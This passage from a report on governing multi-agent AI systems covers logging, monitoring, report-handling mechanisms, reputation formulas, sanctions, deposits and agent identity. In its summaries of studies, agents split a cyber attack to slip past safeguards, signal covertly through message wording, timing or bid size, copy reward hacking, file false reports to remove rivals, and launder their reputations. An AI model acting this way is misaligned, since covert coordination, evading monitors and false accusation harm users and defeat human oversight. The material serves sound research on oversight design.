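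Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed list of options in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, prepared for the Australian government. They do not recommend policies. Where one organisation runs all the agents, they suggest logging the full chain of actions and messages. Each running copy of an agent would have its own identifier, so that investigators could tell identical copies apart, and each identifier would be linked to a named owner.

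Things get harder when agents from different organisations deal with one another. Each organisation keeps its own logs, in its own format and under its own identifiers, and nobody may be able to join them up after a deal goes wrong. For this case Reid and colleagues list three measures:

- a shared identity system, so that any participant can check which operator stands behind an agent
- a shared log in which participants can detect tampering
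- signed records, in which each organisation puts a cryptographic mark on its account of what its own agents did, which only it can produce but anyone can check

A signature stops the signer from later denying that it gave an account, but does not prove that the account is true. Shared logs make dealings public but only partly reveal their quality. In the three-agent example, C could see from the log that A sold B a file, but A would have signed an entry recording an ordinary delivery. To learn that the file was worthless, C would need the file itself or a test result it trusted.

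Operators also have good reasons not to show competitors everything. One option is to share less. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. More openness can also make cooperation worse, as it did in some experiments with appointed enforcers.

These measures assume an agreement that obliges operators to take part. On the open internet, no authority can make them participate, so the measures would depend on operators voluntarily adopting common standards.

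### Speed, volume and private channels

Suppose 50 agents each take 200 actions an hour and one person can check 60 actions an hour, or 0.6% of the total. Even if the checks are random and never miss a breach, deterring a breach that gains an agent 10 takes a penalty of about 1,700. Real reviewers do worse, because under a heavy load people come to trust automated output and approve requests by reflex. Over time they may also lose the skills they need to judge the work.

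Reid and colleagues would let automatic rules handle small, reversible actions and have people review those with large or permanent effects. They would also cap each reviewer's load and slow the agents down when the queue exceeds that cap. Slowing the agents gives up some of the speed that made them attractive, but without it the detection rate falls as the system gets busier, and an agent could time its breach for a busy period.

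They also suggest slipping known errors into the stream and counting how many the reviewers catch. This directly estimates the chance of detection, which most of the calculations in the previous section assumed. The estimate holds only for the kinds of breach the testers thought to plant.

AI monitors can keep up with the volume of agent activity. But they may share the blind spots of the agents they check, particularly if both run on the same model, and they sometimes side with those agents.

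Even a monitor that reads every log can miss an attack if it looks at one agent at a time, because each agent's task may look harmless on its own. Anderson describes a hacking group that got past safeguards by splitting a cyber campaign among several sub-agents. To detect such an attack, a monitor has to examine the agents' logs together. When the agents belong to different organisations, this again requires that someone be able to combine their logs.

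Some communication never reaches the log. In another of Anderson's cases, OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on another company through channels nobody intended them to use. Agents can also hide a signal in the wording of an ordinary message, or in the timing or size of a bid. Some systems let models pass their internal numerical state to one another, which people cannot read as they would a message.

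Operators can narrow these channels by making agents fill in fixed forms instead of writing free text, or having software paraphrase each message before delivery. Paraphrasing blocks many but not all hidden signals. Reid and colleagues also warn against using a monitor's verdicts to train the agents it watches, since that rewards them for avoiding detection. If the channel stays hidden, a monitor can still look at results, such as prices that rise together.

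### Who has a reason to look

Monitoring takes effort and benefits the whole group, so agents are tempted to leave it to others, as they are with punishment. The usual solution is to reward a supervisor for doing it. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) analyses this solution in a theoretical model where a supervising agent sees the workers' output more clearly the more effort it puts into monitoring. The supervisor is self-interested, so the designer must give it a reason to monitor as well as giving the workers a reason to work.

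Operators may even prefer not to know what their agents are doing. When pricing agents learn to keep prices high, for example, their operators usually profit and customers pay more. Reid and colleagues conclude that the shared agreement has to make monitoring compulsory in such cases, because no seller has a reason to start monitoring on its own.

Agents can fail to check even when they share a goal, as Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked either one Claude agent or a team of nine copies of the same model to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, one copy was the manager and the other eight each coded one part. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible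 to do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two other models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the other four models. Testing a model alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

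To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis software, found that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Coders tended to work only on their own part, even when they saw a problem elsewhere. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency.

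They then tried several remedies. The next table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team across all five models, and how much of that gain remains after adjusting for differences in testing, discovery and attempted fixes.

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught (points) | Gain left after allowing for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with group chat | 13 | 3 |
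| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole system's safety and allowed to change any file. Appointing a safety lead closed the gap on average, though unevenly for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. In the document, the manager set out safety requirements before dividing up the work. This hardly affected checking but seems to have made the coders more cautious. The most reliable combination was the safety lead and the document together. The gain from the group chat was not statistically significant.

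Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either; responsibility had to belong to one particular agent.

Finding the harm also explained less of the gap than trying to fix it. Differences in testing account for about 6 points of the single agent's 24-point advantage, differences in discovery for 2 more, and differences in whether anyone tried to fix the harm for another 13. This breakdown depends partly on the order in which the analysis adds the three behaviours, and the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. The pattern was also weaker on the news recommender, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Still, a monitor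 without the authority to act would probably have achieved much less than the safety lead did.

All the agents were Claude models, and none gained from a breach. If the agents had rival operators, a lead chosen from one side would have its own interests to serve.

### When agents can see one another cheat

Agents also learn from the records that are open to all of them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment with 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on the same programming problem for five rounds and could see the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. The researchers planted one agent that cheated every time and 64 that always submitted correct code.

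Cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. Team size did not matter by itself. When agents had no earlier work to look at, none of the 155 in teams of seven cheated, and two of the 159 in teams of 256 did.

Seeing honest work fail led some agents to cheat even when they had no cheating to imitate. In a related test where agents saw only honest code, 14% cheated if all six teammates had failed. The task mattered even more, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

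These agents could see others cheat but did not see anyone penalised for it. A shared log that showed the penalty next to the breach might discourage cheating instead, much as mentioning another agent's fine made one model far more compliant in Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing test. Among fast agents, the penalty would have to appear before neighbours copy the breach, and in this experiment they could copy it in the next round.

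## From report to penalty: evidence and false accusation

A reviewer who can check only 0.6% of what agents do needs a way to choose what to check, so most enforcement starts with a report from another agent. The agent that bought a worthless file knows it is worthless, while a monitor reading the shared log sees only that it was delivered. Reports also spread the work of monitoring across everyone in the system.

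But the reporter often gains from the penalty. Suppose 16 agents advertise on one platform and 64 users each vote for one post per round, so the average agent gets 4 votes. Removing one rival raises the average to 4.27, and removing eight raises it to 8. An agent that cares only about votes and faces no penalty for false reports should accuse every rival.

### Agents that report their competitors

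Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested whether agents would use reports this way. They built three simulated environments:

- On social media, agents write posts advertising a product, and 64 simulated users vote for the ones they prefer. The norms, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid deceptive claims and discrimination, among other things.
- In a chatbot contest, two agents answer the same request and five simulated users pick the better answer. The norms come from OpenAI's usage policies.
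- In a fishery, agents choose how much to take from a lake that starts with 3,000 fish and collapses below 100. The norms require sustainable fishing and honest reports of catches.

Each simulation ran for up to 15 rounds with equal numbers of good and bad agents. Any agent could report any other. At first, every report immediately removed its target, which earned nothing from then on.

Ye and Steinhardt made the bad agents by fine-tuning a model, Qwen3-Next-80B, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples. The examples were of insecure code and bad advice, unrelated to the three environments. The good agents had matching training on secure code and good advice. Every agent's instructions included the norms, a request to report violations and a notice that a report might get its target banned.

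The bad agents broke the norms more often. On social media and in the chatbot contest, they also filed a much larger share of false reports than the good agents did, although nobody had told them to. Good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents wrote down their motives. One planned to report Agent 58 for selling a rival product, because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

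In the fishery, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think the agents were responding to incentives. On the other two platforms, removing any competitor frees up votes, whether or not that competitor broke a norm. In a fishery, overfishing hurts everyone, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report the real offenders. This can't be the whole explanation, since removing a careful fisher also leaves more fish for the rest.

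A reminder in the chatbot contest may have encouraged abuse. To get more reports, the researchers told agents each round to think about their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent had broken a norm. Good agents got the same reminder, so it can't by itself explain the difference between the groups. The pattern also appeared with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. Adding competitors made no clear difference to the rate of false reports.

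The researchers made a second kind of bad agent with prompts alone. One prompt told the agent to win at all costs and didn't mention reports, another hinted that it could use enforcement to get rid of rivals, and a third told it outright to do so. Even the first prompt ruined the fishery. Agents filed so many false reports that most of the group was gone within three rounds.

### Five ways to handle a report

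Ye and Steinhardt kept removal as the penalty and changed what had to happen before it. They compared five mechanisms:

1. Remove on report: any report removes its target.
2. Check first: a small language model reads the target's recent actions and the reporter's reason, and the target goes only if the model finds a clear violation.
3. Penalise failed reports: the model checks every report, and if a report fails, the agent that filed it goes instead.
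4. Weight by reputation: each agent has a score based on how many of its past reports proved valid. A report adds its author's score to the target's suspicion total, and the model checks the target only when that total reaches a threshold.
5. Escalating weights: reputation works in the same way, except that each false report costs its author more than the one before.

The measure compares the share of violators removed with the share of compliant agents removed. Random removal scores 1. A score of 2 means, roughly, that a mechanism removed twice as many violators as random removal would have for the same harm to compliant agents. Bold marks the best score in each row.

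| Environment | Bad agents | Remove on report | Check first | Penalise failed reports | Reputation | Escalating weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Social media | Told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media | Given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Social media | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
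| Chatbots | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots | Told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots | Given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishery | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
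| Fishery | Given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

No mechanism does best in every case because the bad agents misbehave in different ways. Penalising failed reports did best in five rows, all with agents whose prompts steered them towards abusing reports. These agents file so many false reports that the mechanism soon removes them. Among the fine-tuned chatbots, it did worse than random removal. It penalises honest mistakes as harshly as lies, and it removes good agents whose correct reports the small model wrongly rejects.

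The check-first mechanism did best in two settings with agents told only to win, probably because these agents filed fewer false reports, which left less for a reputation score to filter out. Escalating weights came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. With escalating weights, a false report weakens its author's later reports but never removes the author, so an honest mistake does little damage. The drawback is that bad agents sometimes last longer. Escalating weights are still the better choice when the kind of agent isn't known in advance, and they required less checking than the check-first mechanism in eight of the 12 settings.

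Small differences in the table mean little. In a separate test with four runs per setting instead of eight, escalating weights scored 3.13 for the chatbots told to win, compared with 3.93 in the table. The measure also doesn't count how many violators a mechanism eventually removes, so a mechanism that catches a few obvious offenders and then stops can score well.

Agents could see who had been banned, but nobody told them their own reputation scores or how the check had judged their reports. The gains from reputation therefore came from ignoring unreliable reporters, and the experiment doesn't show whether the scores would deter false reports. Agents that knew their scores might report more carefully, or might learn how often they could lie before their reports were ignored.

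### How the reputation scores work

Let v be the number of an agent's reports that the check upheld and f the number it rejected. With symmetric weighting, the agent's reputation is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A newcomer therefore starts at 2/3, the threshold for a check, so a single report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check. An asymmetric version counts each false report three times, replacing f with 3f. With escalation, the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on, for a total of 3f(f + 1)/2.

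For an agent with five valid and five false reports, the fraction is 7/(3 + 5 + 5) = 7/13 with symmetric weighting, 7/(3 + 5 + 15) = 7/23 when each false report counts three times, and 7/(3 + 5 + 45) = 7/53 with escalation.

| Weighting | Reputation after five valid and five false | Reports at that reputation needed for a check | Most false reports in 300 without falling below 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
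| Symmetric | 7/13, about 0.54 | 2 | 100 |
| Each false report counts three times | 7/23, about 0.30 | 3 | 42 |
| Escalating | 7/53, about 0.13 | 6 | 9 |

The last column concerns what Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering, in which an agent files enough true reports to stay credible when it lies. With symmetric weighting, it can lie in a third of its reports forever. Counting each lie three times reduces that to a seventh. With escalation, the agent can't keep lying at any fixed rate, because the number of lies it can tell without losing credibility grows only with the square root of the number of reports it files.

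The formula treats honest mistakes the same as lies. An honest agent that gets every twentieth report wrong falls below its starting reputation at its 120th report, and its score trends downwards from then on. This hardly matters over 15 rounds, but in a lasting market it would eventually silence the most active honest reporters. Making old errors count for less over time would help these reporters, but it would also help patient liars.

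The results also depend on the models used as judges. The model that checked reports during the simulations had only 0.6 billion parameters, because checking with a large model would cost too much at scale. An agent might word its posts to fool such a small model, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test such attacks. A larger model, GPT-5 mini, decided afterwards who had broken a norm. It missed between 20% and 24% of the violators that a stronger judge identified, so some of the reports counted as false may have been true.

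The scoring divides agents too crudely into good and bad. An agent that broke one norm in one round counts as a violator, just like an agent that lied in every post. Real agents will often be honest in some dealings and not in others, and permanent removal would be disproportionate for many of them.

### Getting honest agents to report

A penalty for failed reports can also scare off honest reporters. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, gave a market of 18 trading agents a complaints court. Filing a complaint cost 1. If the court upheld it, the offender paid 5 and the victim received 3, but if the court rejected it, the filer paid another 2. With a chance c of winning, a complaint is worth

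3c − 1 − 2(1 − c) = 5c − 3,

so it pays only if c is above 0.6.

The court decided cases from a public record of trades, so a genuine victim should have expected to win, with a net gain of 2. Agents were still reluctant to file, and defectors rarely faced a penalty. Ng and Shen blame the fee and the fine. Over 200 rounds, the average honest agent earned 852, compared with 1,209 in a market where agents could only talk. The court may not have caused all of that gap, because each market ran only once and the gap had already appeared in the first 50 rounds, before the researchers added agents programmed to cheat.

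Historical communities sometimes penalised failure to report instead. In 1704 the Dutch common of Raalterwoold set a fine of two gold guilders for grazing sheep or cutting sods in a protected area. Its sworn officials had to pay four times as much if they failed to report an offence. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) gives this example from a database of such rules. Such a duty works only if someone can later show that the official knew about the offence.

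Another option is to pay agents for monitoring. Halpern, Kash and Logan designed a system in which agents pay tokens to use a service, and these fees fund the rewards for monitoring. In some cases, no agent breaks a norm in equilibrium. Rewards for accusations would encourage agents to invent them, so any payment should depend on the report proving true. Competition authorities do something similar when they offer leniency to cartel members who confess. Ye and Steinhardt also suggest making each agent review another, chosen at random, every few rounds. An agent that can't choose whom it reviews has less opportunity to target a rival. If everyone knows that it had to give a verdict, it also can't protect itself from retaliation by staying silent.

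### Starting with a light penalty

Graduated sanctions increase with the number or seriousness of an agent's offences. They are Ostrom's fifth principle, and many communities use them. *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022) describes how Wikipedia first warns editors who break its rules of conduct and can eventually ban them. In 1621, the Dutch common of Exel fined members 6 stuivers for each sheep above their allowance, twice that for a second offence, and an amount to be decided for a third.

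The main advantage of graduated sanctions is that they tolerate errors. Suppose monitors wrongly find against a compliant agent in 5% of rounds and rightly find against an agent that always cheats in 25%. If the group excludes agents after one finding, then within 20 rounds it loses 64% of its compliant agents along with nearly all the cheats. If it waits for a third finding, it loses only 8% of the compliant agents over the same period and still removes 91% of the cheats.

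The review *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) favors graduated sanctions over permanent retaliation for the same reason. In a laboratory experiment that supports this view, van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, had people share a resource under either graduated or strict penalties. The graduated penalties worked better in the long term.

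Historical evidence gives less support for graduated sanctions. De Moor and colleagues coded the written rules of 24 commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, some of which lasted for centuries. The rate of graduated sanctions was 7% in the Dutch commons, 1% in the Spanish and zero in the English. More than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried no penalty, compared with about a fifth of the English ones. De Moor and colleagues suggest that Dutch commoners, who made their own rules, understood the reasons for them and needed fewer threats. In England, the local manor court made the rules.

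These records count against the view that a lasting institution needs formal graduated penalties, but they can't rule out informal ones. If a neighbour gives a quiet warning before the first fine, the penalties are graduated, but the archive has no record of the warning. Software agents have no neighbours to warn them this way, so designers who want a gentle first step have to write it into the rules.

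A patient agent can exploit penalties that start light and grow with each detected offence. Suppose the penalties are a warning, then a fine of 20, then exclusion. Each breach gains the agent 10, and monitors catch one in four. An agent that cheats until it is fined commits eight breaches on average, four up to the warning and four more up to the fine. If it then behaves, it has gained 80 and lost 20. If the warning and the fine expire, it can wait and start again. Graduated penalties therefore suit offences that gain little each time, while serious offences should bring the heavier penalties immediately.

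Repeated chances also protect innocent agents only if the judge's errors are independent. A judge that mistakes one agent's normal writing style for deception will probably make the same mistake next round, so three findings from the same model may be little stronger as evidence than one. A second finding from a different model or a person would be safer than one from the same judge.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge, moves from warnings to limits on how often an agent may act, then to suspension and a ban. For agents without memory, or with operators who don't respond, these steps contain the damage instead of deterring it. Limiting an agent to ten edits an hour, for example, limits the harm it can do even if it doesn't understand the penalty. A warning may also prompt the operator to repair the agent.

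### Appeal and repair

Even a careful check will sometimes penalise the wrong agent. With the error rates above, deterring a breach that gains 10 takes a penalty of 50, and a compliant agent loses an average of 2.5 per round to mistakes. Suppose appeals reverse 80% of wrongful findings and 10% of correct ones. The penalty needed falls to about 47, and the compliant agent's average loss falls to less than 0.5 per round. This calculation leaves out the burden of appeals. Guilty agents will appeal too, and each appeal takes up a judge's time.

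An appeal can also show that the rule was wrong. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) works through an imagined case in which a compliance agent withholds a payment of €340,000 because of bad press about the recipient. The recipient's lawyers object that the press record dates from 2023 and that the problem has since been fixed. The review finds that the agent applied the written rule correctly, so the remedy is to add an exception for problems that someone has verified as solved. Automated tests check the exception for conflicts with other rules before it takes effect. A review that checked only for agent error would have left the rule unchanged, and the next recipient in the same position would also have had a payment withheld. The dispute starts three days after the payment was due, a long delay in a market where agents trade by the second.

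Repair lets an offender return to good standing, and an agent that knows it can do so has a reason to cooperate with the enforcer. In *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) propose repair rules for markets of AI agents. Warnings and suspensions expire after a set time, and an agent that has paid a fine can earn credit until it regains full standing.

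Human groups often use a payment or an apology for this purpose. FAO's *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems* explains why an offender would pay without a central authority to force it. The offender must be better off paying than quitting the group for its best alternative. In the earlier exclusion example, membership was worth 18, so an agent would accept any fine below that. An apology from a language model is a weaker signal, because writing one takes almost no effort.

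Restoring an agent's standing is harder when the accusation has spread. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes being publicly attacked by an AI agent after a routine rejection of its code. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations an AI had made up, and later admitted it. Other agents may read such articles when they decide whom to trust. A reporting system can at least keep an accusation private until someone has checked it, and attach any later correction to the original record.

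The reputation formulas also determine how hard it is for a false accuser to recover. After five valid and five false reports, an agent needs 5 more valid reports to return to the starting score of 2/3 with symmetric weighting, 25 when each false report counts three times, and 85 with escalation. Unless the system can recognise the agent behind a new account, the agent can regain that score much more easily by opening one.

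## Identity, deposits and liability: making a penalty stick

A new account would restore an offender's credibility as a reporter, and it would also end a ban, clear a record of warnings and leave any unpaid fine attached to an abandoned name. A penalty therefore needs an identity that is hard to discard and something to take from whoever holds it.

Penalties are harder to make stick on software agents than on people, because an operator can copy, restart or rename an agent within seconds. Small changes to an agent make its identity even less clear. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of a developer who replaces a sanctioned "Model A" with "Model A.1", whose parameters differ by 1%. There is no accepted standard for deciding whether the two are the same agent.

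Any simple definition of the agent being penalized causes problems. If a ban covers one running copy, the operator can start another. If it covers the model, it shuts out every other operator using that model, most of whom did nothing wrong. An agent owns nothing unless its operator gives it a balance to spend, so a fine on the agent alone may be impossible to collect.

### Cheap pseudonyms

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how much a community loses when its members can change names freely. In its model, players meet in random pairs each period and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a player that cheats a cooperator earns 2 while the victim loses 1, and two cheats earn nothing. A fixed share of players leaves each period, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can read the full history of every name, so monitoring is perfect,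 but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old cheat with a new name.

When names are permanent, the players can all cooperate because they punish anyone who cheated in the previous period. But a cheat who can freely change names escapes punishment by returning as a newcomer. Like contagion, a threat to stop all cooperation after any cheating would fail in a large group because mistakes are too common.

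A system of dues does survive, in which established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it because they are treated well afterwards. Suppose a tenth of the players leave each period. Cheating gains 1, and the cheat has a 0.9 chance of still being there next period to be treated as a newcomer again. If established players cheat newcomers with probability x, a newcomer earns 1.9x less in its first period than an established player does. The dues cancel the gain when 0.9 × 1.9x = 1, so x is about 0.58, which means established players have to cheat newcomers in nearly six of every ten meetings.

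This reduces the average player's lifetime total by about 0.53 out of a possible 10, or 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does much better in a large group where mistakes happen. If a fifth of the players left each period, the loss would be 11%. By the same formula, if more than about 38% leave each period, even cheating newcomers at every meeting is too weak a threat. The threat may therefore not work in a market where each agent exists for only a few deals.

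In practice, the dues newcomers face are usually milder. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and game-card traders who make the person without a reputation send a card first. A market for agents could likewise make new accounts deliver before they get paid. Honest newcomers would bear the same burden as returning cheats, though, because the market can't tell them apart.

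A flat fee for each name can fail when players differ widely in wealth. In one version of the model, poor players value money 100 times as much as rich ones. If a tenth of players leave each period, the fee has to be about 111 before a rich player would rather keep its name than cheat and buy another. A poor player's lifetime gain from taking part is only 10, so it stays out. A fee of 10 would let poor players in but do little to deter rich ones from cheating. The problem would be acute for AI agents, whose operators range from students to the largest companies in the world.

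### A deposit in numbers

Unlike a fee, a deposit is returned to an honest agent. Suppose the agent that could gain 15 by selling a worthless file plans to leave the market straight afterwards, so lost business doesn't matter to it. The market holds its deposit until the buyer has had time to test the file. Half of all worthless files are discovered in that time, and their sellers forfeit their deposits.

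| Deposit | Average forfeit after cheating | Average result of cheating once and leaving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +15 |
| 20 | 10 | +5 |
| 40 | 20 | −5 |

A deposit of 40 is enough. Tying it up for a month costs an honest seller 0.2 if the seller could have earned 6% a year on the money. If the market also wrongly confiscates 2% of honest sellers' deposits, that costs another 0.8 per deposit on average. Because the second cost is larger, a fair judge matters more to honest sellers than a short wait.

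A seller could defeat this arrangement by cheating many buyers at once. If it sends worthless files to ten buyers in the same hour, it gains 150 and still has only 40 to lose. The market would have to require a deposit for each open deal or limit the number of open deals per agent. The deposit also has to stay locked for as long as a breach might take to discover, which is easy for a data file but hard for software, where a fault may stay hidden for two years.

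Friedman and Resnick preferred fees to deposits because somebody with authority has to decide who forfeits a deposit, and internet users often distrust such authorities. In some systems, software can make that decision.

### Penalties on blockchain validators

A blockchain is a shared ledger kept by many computers. In a proof-of-stake blockchain, the programs that add entries and vote on them, called validators, must first lock up a deposit. Anyone can create as many validators as they like, under any names, and the names are free. But on Ethereum, the best-known proof-of-stake blockchain, each validator needs a deposit of at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, which makes running many of them expensive.

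Validators lose money for two kinds of conduct. One that goes offline and misses votes loses roughly what it would have earned by voting. One that signs two conflicting blocks, or two votes that contradict each other, suffers a heavier penalty called slashing. Under the rules that Ethereum adopted in its Pectra upgrade of May 2025, slashing works as follows:

1. The validator immediately loses 1/4,096 of its deposit, which is about 0.008 ether out of 32. Before the upgrade it lost 1/32, or a whole ether.
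2. The system expels it but keeps the rest of the deposit locked for about 36 days.
3. Halfway through that time, the system takes a further share of the deposit, equal to three times the share of all deposits slashed in the weeks before and after the offence.

| Share of all deposits slashed in the same period | Further loss on a deposit of 32 ether |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 9.6 |
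| One third or more | 32 (everything) |

A lone offender has probably run the same validator on two machines by mistake, and can do little harm. A third of the validators acting together could stop the ledger from settling or help to rewrite it, so they lose their entire deposits. This partly solves the problem of offences whose gains are too large to deter, because the penalty rises with the offending group's power.

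A thousand AI agents built on one model may make the same mistake at the same time without colluding, and a penalty that grows with the number of offenders would ruin their operators. Such a penalty would also discourage operators from using the most popular model, and that might benefit the system as a whole.

Slashing is also unusually easy to judge, because two contradictory signatures prove the offence and anyone can check them without knowing what the validator intended or what happened outside the ledger. Very few of the norms that matter among agents can be checked this way. A market still needs a judge to decide whether a file was worthless or an advertisement was misleading.

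### A judge's record instead of police

Judges who heard medieval merchants' disputes often had nobody to enforce their judgments. A trader could cheat at a fair in Champagne and go home to another country, leaving the court with nothing to seize. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how a judge might still have kept such traders honest by recording who owed what.

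In the model, no two traders ever meet twice, and none can see how a partner behaved in earlier deals. Before each deal, a trader may pay to ask the judge whether its partner has an unpaid judgment. Each trader then deals honestly or cheats. A victim may pay to bring a complaint, but only if it asked the judge about its partner beforehand. The judge, who in the model's first version is honest and never wrong, awards damages. If the offender refuses to pay, the judge records the refusal.

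One of their examples sets harsh conditions: an honest deal earns 1, cheating earns 7, half of any payment is lost before it reaches the victim, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Step | Cost to the trader | Why the trader does it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the partner | 1/3 | A trader that hasn't asked can't complain, so its partner will cheat it |
| Deal honestly | 6 in forgone gain | Cheating brings a judgment that costs 6 to pay |
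| Complain | 3 | The damages received are 3 |
| Pay the judgment | 6 | Refusing would forfeit all future trade, worth 6 |

The last figure comes from the same formula as the loss from exclusion. Each future deal is worth 2/3 after the fee for asking, and 0.9 × 2/3 ÷ 0.1 = 6. Asking is well worth the fee, but the other three conditions in the table only just hold. If traders were less patient or complaints cost more, the system would fail.

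The other traders also have to shun a trader with an unpaid judgment, and they lose nothing by doing so because they expect it to cheat them anyway. Only traders that asked about a partner's record may complain, so a trader that skips the check loses its own protection. Without this rule, traders would normally leave the checking to others. As long as everyone follows the system, nobody cheats or complains, and the only running cost is the fee for asking.

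Historians dispute whether the fairs worked this way. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) found that public institutions, not private judges, enforced the contracts. The model's logic doesn't depend on the history, but the best-known example of a market without public courts may have relied on them, which is a reason for caution about designing agent markets without them.

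Several of the costs in the table would be far lower for software agents. An agent can look up a record in milliseconds for almost nothing, attach its logs to a complaint, and pay damages with little lost in the transfer. It is less certain that agents would use the system, since those in Ng and Shen's market rarely complained even when complaining should have been profitable.

A larger obstacle is that every trader in the model keeps one name permanently. If cheats could return under a new name, the judge would find no unpaid judgments against them, and they would never have a reason to pay. So the judge's record can't replace dues or deposits. A market could combine the record with deposits by requiring a large deposit from any agent with an empty record, then reducing it as the agent completes honest deals.

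### What a penalty can take from an agent

A market can penalize an agent in ways other than taking its money. Idowu and colleagues sort penalties into those that lower an agent's reward or score, those that reduce its capabilities and those that restrict its participation. The next table breaks these down further and adds the deposit.

| Penalty | What it takes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged reputation | The chance of being chosen for valuable deals | A new account starts with a fresh score |
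| Lower limits | The size or number of deals allowed | The operator spreads the work over several accounts |
| Narrower permissions | Tools, communication channels or shared memory | The operator supplies the same tool from elsewhere |
| Lost access | All dealings, for a time or for good | The agent moves to another market |
| Forfeited deposit | Money | The gain is larger, or the agent withdraws in time |
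| Retraining | The tendency to offend | Only someone who controls the model can do it |
| Removal | The running copy | The operator starts another |

Access can be withdrawn in stages. An agent might first be limited to a few partners in a probationary pool, then suspended for a fixed period, and permanently excluded only after repeated or severe breaches. Probation keeps the agent under observation and lets it earn back full access, which gives its operator a reason to keep its existing identity rather than register a new one.

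Retraining is the one penalty that changes what the agent tends to do, and simple learning programs respond to it strongly. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high together. The experimenters then penalized a program during learning whenever its price exceeded the market average. As they raised the penalty, collusion fell almost to zero. However, they controlled the learning of every program in the market. A marketplace can't retrain somebody else's agent, but it can refuse to readmit the agent until the operator shows that the fault is gone.

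Any of these penalties can also deter useful cooperation. If a market punishes every pattern that looks like collusion, an agent may stop sharing a delivery van or a security warning with a competitor, because both involve coordination.

### When the operator or developer should pay

Operators carry out most of the escapes listed in the table, so a penalty that reaches the operator prevents many of them at once. Renaming the agent doesn't help if the same company is still liable. The law already treats employers this way when their employees cause harm. Shavell (1986) argues in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that for such extended liability to reduce risk, the other party must have its own assets at stake and be able to control the conduct.

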